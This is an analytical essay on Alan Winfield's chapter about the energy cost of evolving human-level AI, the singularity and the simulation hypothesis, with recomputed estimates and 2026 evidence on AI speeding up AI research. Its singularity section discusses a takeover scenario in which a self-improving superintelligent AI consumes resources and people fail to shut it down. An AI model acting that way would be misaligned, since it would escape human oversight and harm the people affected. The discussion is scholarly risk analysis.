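# Alan Winfield on the energy costs of simulating human intelligence, the singularity and the simulation hypothesis

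## The essay, its sources and its three claims

*On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* (2019) is an essay by the British roboticist Alan Winfield about how much energy it takes to simulate complex things. Winfield makes three claims. The first is that evolving an AI with the general abilities of a human inside a computer would take as much energy as all of humanity uses in about 200 years. The second is that a runaway growth of machine intelligence that threatens humanity is possible but improbable, because five things would all have to happen first. The third is that we are not living in a computer simulation, because simulating a complex system takes more energy than the system consumes, so a full simulation of a universe would need more energy than that universe contains.

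Winfield trained as an electronic engineer, co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and is professor emeritus of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE Bristol). His research covers swarms of simple robots and robots that run a simulation of themselves before they act, and he has helped write standards on the ethics and transparency of robots. Parts of the essay rest more on his career of building and using simulators than on measurement.

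### How the essay came together

The essay is the last of sixteen chapters in Adamatzky and Kendon's *From Astrophysics to Unconventional Computation* (2019), a Festschrift (a volume of essays in a scholar's honour) marking the computer scientist Susan Stepney's sixtieth birthday. Springer issued the e-book on 16 April 2019 and the hardback on 2 May, but the copyright date is 2020, so citations may give either year. UWE Bristol's repository lists the chapter as not peer reviewed, and Winfield describes it as "personal reflections". Stepney also influenced its theme, since Winfield says that conversations with her, and projects she gave him the chance to join, made him think hard about simulation.

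Little of the text was new in 2019. That July, Winfield told readers of his blog that they would recognise themes from earlier posts, and the wording is often the same too. The opening pages, on why robots will not soon match people, began as *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), a post that the robotics site Robohub republished. Winfield wrote it to dispute a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, then Google's newest director of engineering. In the essay, he extended his forecast to 2039 and 2049 for the same five reasons.

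The energy estimate starts with a four-page conference paper. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014) puts rough bounds on the energy natural evolution used to produce humans, then asks how the energy needed for artificial evolution might grow with brain size. The 200-year figure is not in the paper. Winfield worked it out in a blog post of 19 July 2014, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, and reused it nearly word for word in the essay. Before the essay, he returned to the point in *Robot Bodies and how to Evolve them* (2014), which describes a keynote in which he told fellow engineers that people in his field often overlook how much energy evolution uses.

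The part on the singularity is based on an article that Winfield wrote for the *Observer* newspaper in August 2014. Winfield moved two of the article's footnotes, on why an AI might struggle to understand and improve itself, into the main text. The last part reproduces most of *Relax, we're not living in a computer simulation*, a post that Winfield wrote on 8 July 2016 after the entrepreneur Elon Musk said he thought we probably were. The essay leaves out a sentence in which Winfield said there were lots of good reasons why a simulation uses more energy than the real thing, asked readers to take his word for it, and promised to write about them another time. It does not give those reasons either.

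Although the essay is dated 2019, its arguments come from 2014 to 2016, and its examples of impressive AI are Siri and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Winfield links the three subjects on the grounds that each concerns the simulation of a complex system, and "simulation, like any physical process, costs energy". His arguments about evolution and a simulated universe depend on this point, but energy plays almost no part in his discussion of the singularity, where he questions whether a machine could understand and improve itself. The connection was clearer in the conference paper, which responded to the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that once artificial evolution produces an AI, a better evolutionary algorithm will soon produce a superior one. If artificial evolution requires too much energy to be practical, it can't lead to the singularity in this way.

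Much also depends on what "simulation" means. Winfield counts every AI as a simulation of natural intelligence, in a loose sense. In another 2014 post, he compared AI to an aircraft, which imitates a bird's flight but really does fly. The comparison seems right, but we can't work out how much fuel an aircraft needs from how much a bird eats. An estimate based on the number of neurons and synapses in a human brain assumes a much stricter kind of simulation, one that copies the brain at roughly that level of detail. Winfield says in a footnote that this assumption is almost certainly not safe.

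### Terms and quantities

Winfield uses *human-equivalent AI* to mean an AI or robot with the general competencies of a person. Besides the kind of intelligence that IQ tests measure, he thinks it would need emotional intelligence, an understanding of what other people believe and intend, a mind and body designed together, and probably years of development. He classes AlphaGo as "narrow AI" because beating every human at one intellectual task does not meet this standard.

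He sees three ways to get there: design it, reverse-engineer it from the brain, or evolve it. In *artificial evolution*, a program scores each design in a population, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. The attraction is that nobody has to understand how the winning design works. To score a design, the program runs it in a *fitness test*, usually in a simulated world, and measures how well it does. Winfield gives a typical case from his own field, a robot controller with perhaps 100 artificial neurons. A population of 100 over 1,000 generations requires 100,000 fitness tests. A good desktop computer might finish them in ten hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules, which is roughly what a person burns in a day.

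The energy costs become a concern when they reach the scale of *exajoules* (EJ). One exajoule is 10^18 joules, or about 278 terawatt-hours. Humanity used about 539 EJ of primary energy in 2010, the year Winfield uses for comparison, which is an average of about 17 terawatts. One exajoule is also the food energy that about 330 million people eat in a year at 2,000 kilocalories a day. When a commenter wondered whether the Human Brain Project, a European effort to model the brain, had ignored the energy problem, Winfield replied that supercomputers draw megawatts and that the gap between mega and exa is huge. A one-megawatt machine would take about 32,000 years to use one exajoule.

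A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a unit of computing work, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOPS, with a final S, is the number of these per second. The energy a FLOP takes depends on the hardware. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a blog post on aleph.se by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written at length on brain emulation, gives a figure of about a nanojoule for graphics processors of the time. At that rate, an exajoule is enough for 10^27 FLOP. The energy needed per FLOP has long been falling, so any energy estimate for a fixed amount of computing goes out of date.

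The *Landauer limit* is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. One FLOP on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so the minimum energy for a FLOP is higher than this, though still far below a nanojoule. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less, but they would still need energy to correct errors. Winfield does not use the Landauer limit, but it matters to his argument because it bounds how energy-efficient ordinary computing can become.

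He relies instead on *Kleiber's law* from biology, which says that an animal's energy use is proportional to its mass raised to an exponent. Winfield puts this exponent between 0.66 and 0.75, so an animal ten times heavier needs only about five times the energy. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Winfield conjectures that simulated creatures might follow a similar line, with neurons and synapses in place of mass, and that the slope for artificial evolution would be greater than 1, so the cost would grow faster than the brain does.

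The *singularity* is the idea that everything changes once AI passes human intelligence. Winfield identifies two parts to this idea. The first is the *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI builds a smarter one until no human can follow how the latest one works. The second is that from then on humans can no longer predict the future and have in some sense lost control of it.

The *simulation hypothesis*, which Winfield calls simulationism, is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. People often confuse it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *simulation argument*, as Winfield does, but the argument has a weaker conclusion. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their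 own history, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Someone can therefore accept the argument without believing that we live in a simulation.

### Simulations as instruments

Winfield ends the essay by criticising AI researchers' methods. He thinks they have not grasped that an AI or a robot is a working model of some element of natural intelligence, with a scientific use like that of a microscope. Scientists calibrate a microscope, check it against known samples and learn where it gives misleading results. Winfield wants the same care taken with simulations of intelligence. Without it, he would be suspicious of any claim about what such a model teaches us or how faithful it is.

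Winfield had been saying this to colleagues for years. In November 2014 he warned fellow roboticists that if they sent him a paper whose results came from simulation, he would probably recommend rejection. He meant papers in which researchers propose an algorithm, run it in a simulator and declare that it works. He wanted to know which simulator they had used, how they had validated it, what real robot (if any) the simulated one represented, and how the simulator's simplifications might have affected the results. He makes his students turn off the renderer, the software that animates the robots, because an attractive animation makes people believe what they see, and he prefers dull graphs. He admitted that one of his own most cited papers would have failed his test. The idea of a simulation as a scientific instrument came from a project in which Stepney was a leading figure, and she edited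 a book with that phrase in its title, so the essay's closing pages are partly a tribute to her.

This is a good standard, but Winfield's own essay has trouble meeting it. His curve for the energy required for artificial brains has, as he says, only one or two known points, both at the very bottom of the scale, and he extends it by ten orders of magnitude or more. Nobody has calibrated that extrapolation, so the 200-year figure deserves the suspicion he recommends for other people's simulations.

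His other complaint is that AI has no general mathematical theory of intelligence. Much of the research therefore proceeds by small ad hoc improvements, which yield valuable narrow products. Winfield compares pursuing human-equivalent AI this way to building particle accelerators without the Standard Model, the theory physicists use to decide which particles to look for. In the version of the conclusion on his blog, he also writes that energy costs are likely to limit progress. His preprint of the chapter lacks that sentence.

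The two obstacles complement each other more than Winfield makes explicit. Without understanding intelligence, it is hard to design a mind or reverse-engineer one, but evolution needs no theory, so the energy estimate has to rule out that approach. The argument is weak because these three approaches may not be the only ones. A method that finds working designs without a theory, and with much less energy than evolution, would avoid both objections.

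### Reception

Winfield's argument has drawn little response. The electronics magazine Elektor summarised the conference paper clearly in *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?* but did not test its numbers. The article also misstates Kleiber's law by saying that energy use rises linearly with body weight, when the relationship is a straight line only on logarithmic axes. Robohub ran Winfield's post on evolution as *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014) and later republished his post on simulation (2016), but neither is independent coverage. A personal blog post, *Is the singularity cost prohibitive?*, agrees with him that exhaustive evolutionary computation will not bring about the singularity, and suggests that the singularity is more like a horizon, always some distance ahead however fast technology moves.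 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists one citation of the 2014 paper. No scholar appears to have published a reply to the chapter.

The closest thing to a direct critique is a comment under the 2016 post. The commenter, who claimed to be a physicist, mainly objected that Winfield assumes the universe running the simulation has the same limits and physical laws as ours, which nobody inside the simulation could know. The commenter also argued that Occam's razor helps people find elegant possibilities but gives no reason to believe them, and that the inhabitants of a simulation might not be able to notice its imperfections. One other commenter replied and agreed.

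The fullest opposing case on AI's energy needs is Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), a report that shares its title with his blog post. Someone using Sandberg's name commented on the Elektor article, so he may well have known of Winfield's paper. But he wrote the post in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg argues that an AI's energy needs may have little to do with a brain's, since a program could work on higher-level representations and skip the billions of neural firings. His argument also applies to some parts of Winfield's estimate, but not all. Most of the strong counterarguments were likewise replies to other people who had reasoned in a similar way to Winfield, and how far each applies to his particular numbers has to be considered separately.

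## The energy cost of evolving a human-level mind

Nobody has artificially evolved anything close to a human mind, so Winfield can't measure the energy required and instead estimates it in two ways. He puts bounds on the energy natural evolution used, and he separately scales up the energy needed to evolve a simple robot controller to a human-sized brain. The 200-year figure comes only from the scaling calculation.

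### What natural evolution spent

For the upper bound, Winfield adds up all the solar energy that living things have ever captured. Photosynthesis now stores about 3,000 EJ a year in biomass. He applies that rate to the 390 million years since plants spread across the land, which gives 1.17 × 10^12 EJ. For the 3 billion years before that, he counts only photosynthesis in the sea, which accounts for about half of today's total. At 1,500 EJ a year, that adds 4.5 × 10^12 EJ, for a sum of about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. This is an upper bound because the energy supported every organism that has ever lived, and some of it ended up in fossil fuels.

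Winfield's lower bound, about 8,000 EJ, counts only our direct ancestors. He divides the human line into seven stages: single-celled organisms, multi-celled organisms, sea vertebrates, land vertebrates, mammals, primates and hominids. For each stage he estimates how much energy an individual used in a day, how long it took to reproduce and how many ancestors were alive at once. He leaves out the later evolution of plants and insects, although humans depend on both for food.

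Winfield's inputs give a tenth of his total. A hominid that uses 8,500 kJ a day and reproduces at 15 needs about 46.5 million kJ to reach that age. Multiplying by 1,000 individuals and 400,000 generations gives 18.6 EJ, but his table lists 186 EJ. All seven stages are too high by a factor of ten, and the corrected total is about 790 EJ. He probably took an exajoule to be 10^14 kJ, when it is 10^15 kJ. His later blog post uses the correct conversion.

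The time to reproduction doesn't affect the result, because slower breeding means proportionally fewer generations. The result is daily energy use multiplied by the number of days and the population size, and Winfield admits he can do "little more than guess" the population size. About 70% of the corrected total comes from the mammal stage, where he guessed a population of 10,000 animals.

The two bounds are almost ten orders of magnitude apart. The true figure depends on how much of the Earth's life had to exist for humans to evolve, and Winfield thinks we cannot know this, since species continually reshape the conditions in which other species evolve. He offers the bounds as a reason for AI researchers to be less optimistic, because they show how much else had to evolve alongside us, but he doesn't claim that a computer would have to use as much energy.

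### From a simple robot to a human brain

Winfield calculates the total energy cost of artificial evolution as E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. For his robot controller, g is 1,000 and p is 100, and the ten-hour run uses 9,000 kJ.

It is hard to work out how e grows with the creature's complexity. Winfield's version of Kleiber's law is e ∝ C^X(F), where C is complexity, which he suggests measuring by the number of synapses, and the exponent X depends on F, the fidelity of the simulation. He has no data from which to estimate X, and the result is very sensitive to it. He treats the controller as roughly comparable to the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, at least 20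 billion times as many synapses as the worm. With that 20-billion-fold increase, e would rise about 50 million times if X were 0.75, as it may be for animals, and about 2 trillion times if X were 1.2.

Winfield settles on an increase of 10^10 to 10^12 and expects the exponent, X, to be above 1, which seems reasonable. The work of updating a simulated network grows roughly in proportion to its number of connections, which alone gives an exponent of about 1, and a more complex creature probably also needs a longer test.

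Winfield estimates the energy for one human-level candidate at 0.1 EJ. He multiplies this by 1,000,000 to account for the generations, the population, co-evolving species and the many runs that would fail and have to be restarted. The total is 100,000 EJ, or 186 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ a year. He rounds this to 200 years.

### Recomputing the 200 years

Winfield does not show how he gets 0.1 EJ, and it doesn't follow from his other numbers. The robot controller's run consisted of 100,000 fitness tests, so each test used 90 J. (He divides the run in the same way to get his figure of 9 J an hour for each simulated robot.) Multiplying 90 J by 10^10 to 10^12 gives roughly 10^12 to 10^14 J, but 0.1 EJ is 10^17 J, at least a thousand times more.

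The figure does match if e is the energy used by the whole run, since scaling 9,000 kJ by 10^10 gives 0.09 EJ. If Winfield used that value for e, he counted the population and generations twice, once in the 9,000 kJ and again in the factor of a million. The chart in the 2014 paper suggests that he did, since its axis for e starts at 1,000 kJ, more than 10,000 times the energy of one test. With 90 J per test and everything else unchanged, the total falls from 100,000 EJ to between 1 and 90 EJ.

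Longer tests could make up the difference. Winfield says his scale factor is probably too low for this reason, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Suppose the robot's test covers one minute of simulated life. A test a thousand times longer would cover 17 hours, and one a hundred thousand times longer would cover ten weeks. Neither seems long enough to judge a mind that, in Winfield's view, would take years to develop. A test covering twenty years would be about ten million times longer than the robot's, and the total could then reach 900 million EJ. The same method can therefore give totals from 1 EJ to nearly a billion EJ, and Winfield gives no reason in the essay to pick 100,000.

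The factor of a million is probably too small. Even the simple controller took 100,000 tests, which leaves only a factor of ten for larger populations, more generations, other species and failed runs. Winfield calls the factor very optimistic, and his own table implies 400 million hominids in our ancestry, not counting earlier animals. The 2014 paper also argues that evolving a complex mind would require whole ecosystems of co-evolving artificial species, which would take many orders of magnitude more energy than his chart suggests. To show how quickly energy use rises, Winfield cites work by Auerbach and Bongard that used 100 CPU-years to evolve virtual creatures that only had to move efficiently over ridged, icy ground. That is nearly 90,000 times as long as the ten-hour run.

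Hardware has improved too. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the best AI chips has historically doubled every two years. If the computers running the evolution improved at that rate from 2014 to 2026, they would need about 1/64 of the energy, and Winfield's 186 years would shrink to a little under three. This estimate may be too optimistic, since a physics simulator doesn't necessarily run well on AI chips.

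### Whether evolution has to be repeated

Chalmers, whose optimism prompted Winfield's paper, reasons that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people probably can too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that this argument can be read in two ways. One is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to engineer, whatever the method, because a blind process produced it. The other is that fast enough computers will be able to repeat evolution's search. Winfield's estimate is an objection only to the second. A reader of his 2014 blog post pointed him to a paper by Bostrom, possibly this one, but the essay does not cite it.

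Shulman and Bostrom are even more pessimistic than Winfield about repeating evolution by brute force. They estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons between them, and ask what it would take to simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year of computing. Depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is, they get between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS, sustained for the whole year. (Their stated inputs seem to give 10^34 at the low end, which would make the task a thousand times harder.)

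Recent AI training runs offer a way to estimate how much energy this computation would take. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh of electricity and about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That is about 450 billion operations per joule. At that efficiency, even 10^31 FLOPS for a year would take about 700 million EJ, or 7,000 times Winfield's total. The high end would take a billion times more energy than photosynthesis has ever captured.

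But Shulman and Bostrom don't think an engineer would need to do all this. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Much of natural selection also acts on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could select directly for reasoning, set tests of increasing difficulty and use a much simpler world than the real one. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. Starting from 700 million EJ, a saving of five orders leaves 7,000 EJ, which is still prohibitive. A saving of ten leaves 0.07 EJ, about an hour of the world's energy use.

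Shulman and Bostrom also raise a problem for any allowance for failed runs. However rarely evolution produces intelligent life, everyone who asks how often it does so lives on a planet where it succeeded. We therefore can't directly infer from our own history whether a repeat would usually work or would fail on all but one planet in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom think that details of the evolutionary record provide some evidence against the lowest success rates, but not enough to settle the question. By using a factor of a million, Winfield assumes that success isn't extremely rare.

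The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also considers the computation infeasible. His *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) reviewed the best results in the field and found that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counts a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system he criticises took more than six million generations to evolve a program that printed "I love all humans".

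This is only partly independent support for Winfield. Yampolskiy takes his figures for simulating neurons from Shulman and Bostrom. Another estimate he quotes, 10^50 operations, includes copying DNA in every cell on Earth, which an AI developer could skip. He also argues that evolving a mind in software may be difficult regardless of energy. Evolution works by small improvements, but a small change to a computer program usually breaks it, so there may be no gradual path to a better one. If so, cheaper computing would help less than the energy estimates suggest.

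Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that researchers put too little effort into evolving machine intelligence, because most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution and not within any one person's lifetime. He suggests starting from a digital equivalent of simple multicellular organisms, so that the computer doesn't have to repeat the billions of years of evolution that came before them. By Winfield's accounting, this would save little energy, because the single-celled stage lasts 3 billion years in his table but contributes only about 11 of the corrected 790 EJ. Most of the energy goes into testing large animals, which Hannun's approach would still have to do.

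### The energy used to train AI today

Developers have built very capable AI without repeating evolution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records. At Grok 4's efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 0.0002 EJ of electricity, some 450 million times less than Winfield's 100,000 EJ.

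| Process | Energy (EJ) | Time at the world's 2010 rate of energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All photosynthesis to date, Winfield | 5.7 × 10^12 | 10.6 billion years |
| Brute-force evolution, low end, Shulman and Bostrom, at Grok 4's efficiency | 700 million | 1.3 million years |
| Artificial evolution, Winfield | 100,000 | 186 years |
| Human ancestors only, recomputed | 790 | 18 months |
| Artificial evolution, recomputed at 90 J per test | 1 to 90 | 15 hours to 2 months |
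| Training run of 10^26 operations | 0.0002 | 13 seconds |

The last row leaves some things out. The strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, according to a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that developers also use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final run. These corrections are far too small to close the gap. Ostrovsky puts the power used by all the world's AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, or roughly one exajoule a year. At that rate, using 100,000 EJ would take about 100,000 years.

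The comparison with language models shows that the energy used by evolution is a poor guide to the energy needed for AI in general, because developers train these models in a way that Winfield's estimate doesn't cover. It doesn't prove his estimate wrong, because a language model is not a human-equivalent AI in his sense, which would also need a body and probably a childhood.

Part of the difference comes from the method of search. A fitness test scores a whole design without showing which parts to change. Language models learn mainly by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts them all together. A network may have billions of these numbers, so each step provides far more guidance than a fitness score does.

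The other part is the training data. Ostrovsky notes that language models learn from a significant share of all the text on the internet. People wrote most of that text, using brains that evolution had produced and knowledge that earlier generations had built up. A model trained on it gets much of the benefit of natural evolution without anyone having to spend that energy again. In Winfield's terms, this is closest to reverse-engineering, except that developers copy what people have written rather than the structure of their brains. They don't need to understand how the result works, which was the original appeal of using evolution.

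AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a more efficient form of evolution. It uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the better ones. This process has variation, selection and inheritance, but the changes are not random, because the language models have learned from human code which edits are likely to work. They therefore avoid many of the broken programs that Yampolskiy saw as the main obstacle. People still supply the starting program and the scoring test. AlphaEvolve improves particular algorithms and gets its programming ability from the language models, so its energy use is little help in estimating how much energy it would take to evolve that ability from nothing.

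## Whether human-level AI would lead to a singularity

Artificial evolution is only one way to reach human-level AI, but Winfield doubts that any other way will succeed soon. Even if one did, he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. He bases both doubts on his view of what intelligence consists of and how hard it is to improve.

### The forecast for 2029, 2039 and 2049

Winfield is confident that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049. For the two earlier dates, this was close to mainstream opinion. A survey he cites found that the median expert expected a 50% chance of human-level AI during the 2040s. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that the idea deserves serious attention, but even he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

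Winfield gives five reasons, three of which follow from what he means by human-equivalent AI. Such a machine needs several kinds of intelligence, so doing well on IQ-style problems is not enough. It needs a body and a mind designed together, which engineers do not know how to do. It also needs years of development, so even a robot with the right potential might not have grown up by 2029. Nor will computing power suffice. Winfield compares it to the 150,000 tons of marble in a cathedral, which are no use without a design and people who know how to build it. Finally, nobody had worked out how to make a machine that learns something in one setting and applies it to completely different problems. (He does not require the robot to be conscious.)

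The state of general learning has changed most. Winfield thought the gap between the AI of his day and general intelligence was as wide as the gap between current spaceflight and travel faster than light, because each existing system was good at only one thing. That comparison is much less convincing now that the leading language models of 2026 write software, translate and do research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. These models do less well in wholly unfamiliar settings. According to The Decoder, the best model in July 2026 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out what to do in game-like environments without being given instructions or goals.

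A long childhood also seems less necessary than Winfield expected, at least for intellectual skills. Sandberg noted in 2016 that a neural network could learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its own models, lists theory of mind among the abilities that AI systems at first lacked but later acquired. Winfield was right that computing power is not enough, since progress has also required better data and training methods. His requirement for a body remains unmet, because no robot has a person's general physical competence.

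He could therefore still be right about robots in 2029. But an intelligence explosion requires skill at AI research, not a robot that can do everything a person can. Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to people who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument needs only one ability that increases the power to build systems with more of that ability, and he suggests programming as a candidate. Other abilities would then grow too, as long as better programmers can build systems that have them.

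### The five conditions

Winfield thinks a superintelligent AI would become a danger to humanity only if five things all happened:

1. People build a human-equivalent AI.
2. The AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It improves itself and produces a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

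Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable, though not impossible, but he assigns no probabilities. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. The overall risk therefore depends much more on how likely each condition is than on the number of conditions.

The conditions also affect one another. An AI that fully understood itself would be more likely to improve itself, and if those two conditions always went together, the 3% would become 6%. Winfield says that every condition needs detailed consideration, but he examines only whether people will build the AI, whether it could understand itself and whether it could improve itself. People would pull the plug only if they noticed the problem in time and were still able and willing to act.

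People could also build a superintelligent AI themselves, without any machine having to redesign itself. Chalmers added that a system with much less general ability than a human could begin the cycle of self-improvement if it were good enough at designing its successor, although he thought it far from obvious that such systems would exist. If they do, the cycle could begin before anyone has built a human-equivalent AI in Winfield's sense.

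### Improving a system without fully understanding it

Winfield argues that an AI as capable as most people could not redesign itself. It would need to know everything its design team knew and have insights that the team had missed. He calls this "not impossible but surely very unlikely", and notes that humans still have a very incomplete understanding of how they work.

The people who improve AI today don't meet this standard either, since they can make a language model better without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Winfield accepts that artificial evolution could work without such understanding, so it is odd that he expects an AI to need it to make progress.

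Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where past improvements came from. They trained models on different combinations of a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. An AI could find and filter better text without knowing much about its own internal workings. The training runs were some ten million times smaller than the largest Claude runs that Kaplan describes, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

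Anthropic has also measured how well its models do parts of this research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had achieved about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

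Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The best model from the previous November was preferred 51% of the time, so the models seem to be improving. They did the work without the full self-understanding that Winfield asks for.

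### Whether each gain is harder than the last

Winfield also objects that each increase in intelligence will probably be harder than the last, which would slow a self-improving AI. He is probably right about the difficulty. But a more capable AI also gets more research done in a month, so whether progress slows depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the AI's research output.

Suppose that research speed doubles every time capability doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take less than four years. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the next two take 15 months and 18.75 months, and ten doublings take 33 years. Progress speeds up when the factor is below 2 and slows down when it is above 2, even though the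 work gets harder in both cases. Winfield gives no reason to think the factor is above 2.

Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build a better one than people could, and so on. After enough steps, the result is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% improvement might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. He doubts this will happen, because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer,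 with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad finds this unconvincing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He points out that Turing is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Progress can accelerate for a while without doing so indefinitely. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad also questions whether Turing's advantage was small and whether it lay in intelligence, since many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing computers.

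Thorstad thinks that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs unusually strong evidence, and he expects several things to slow growth. Good ideas become harder to find, and energy, materials and the laws of physics impose limits. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad earlier called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible", but in the version published in 2024 he calls them "undersupported". He doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

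One of his main examples is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, the capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years, but the research needed to keep this up grew eighteenfold. Over some 21 doublings, that is about 14% more work each time, a factor of 1.14. In the example above, progress slows only if the factor is above 2. Rising difficulty at this rate would not prevent an explosion if research speed really did double each time.

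Thorstad has a better argument that it would not double. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But whether the gains are linear depends largely on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so each equal rise in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about the same factor. Chalmers had already warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one.

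Measuring research speed directly is more useful. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, takes this approach in a note on a paper about the economics of AI that improves AI. Two of the paper's co-authors write that the most uncertain quantity in their model is how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They discuss possible shortages of data, computing and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

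### AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the work of AI research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

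METR looked for the effect on AI progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data about the company's models, computing and staff. As Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated pace of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

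Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her extrapolation depends on each gain in research speed producing the next, which Winfield and Thorstad doubt.

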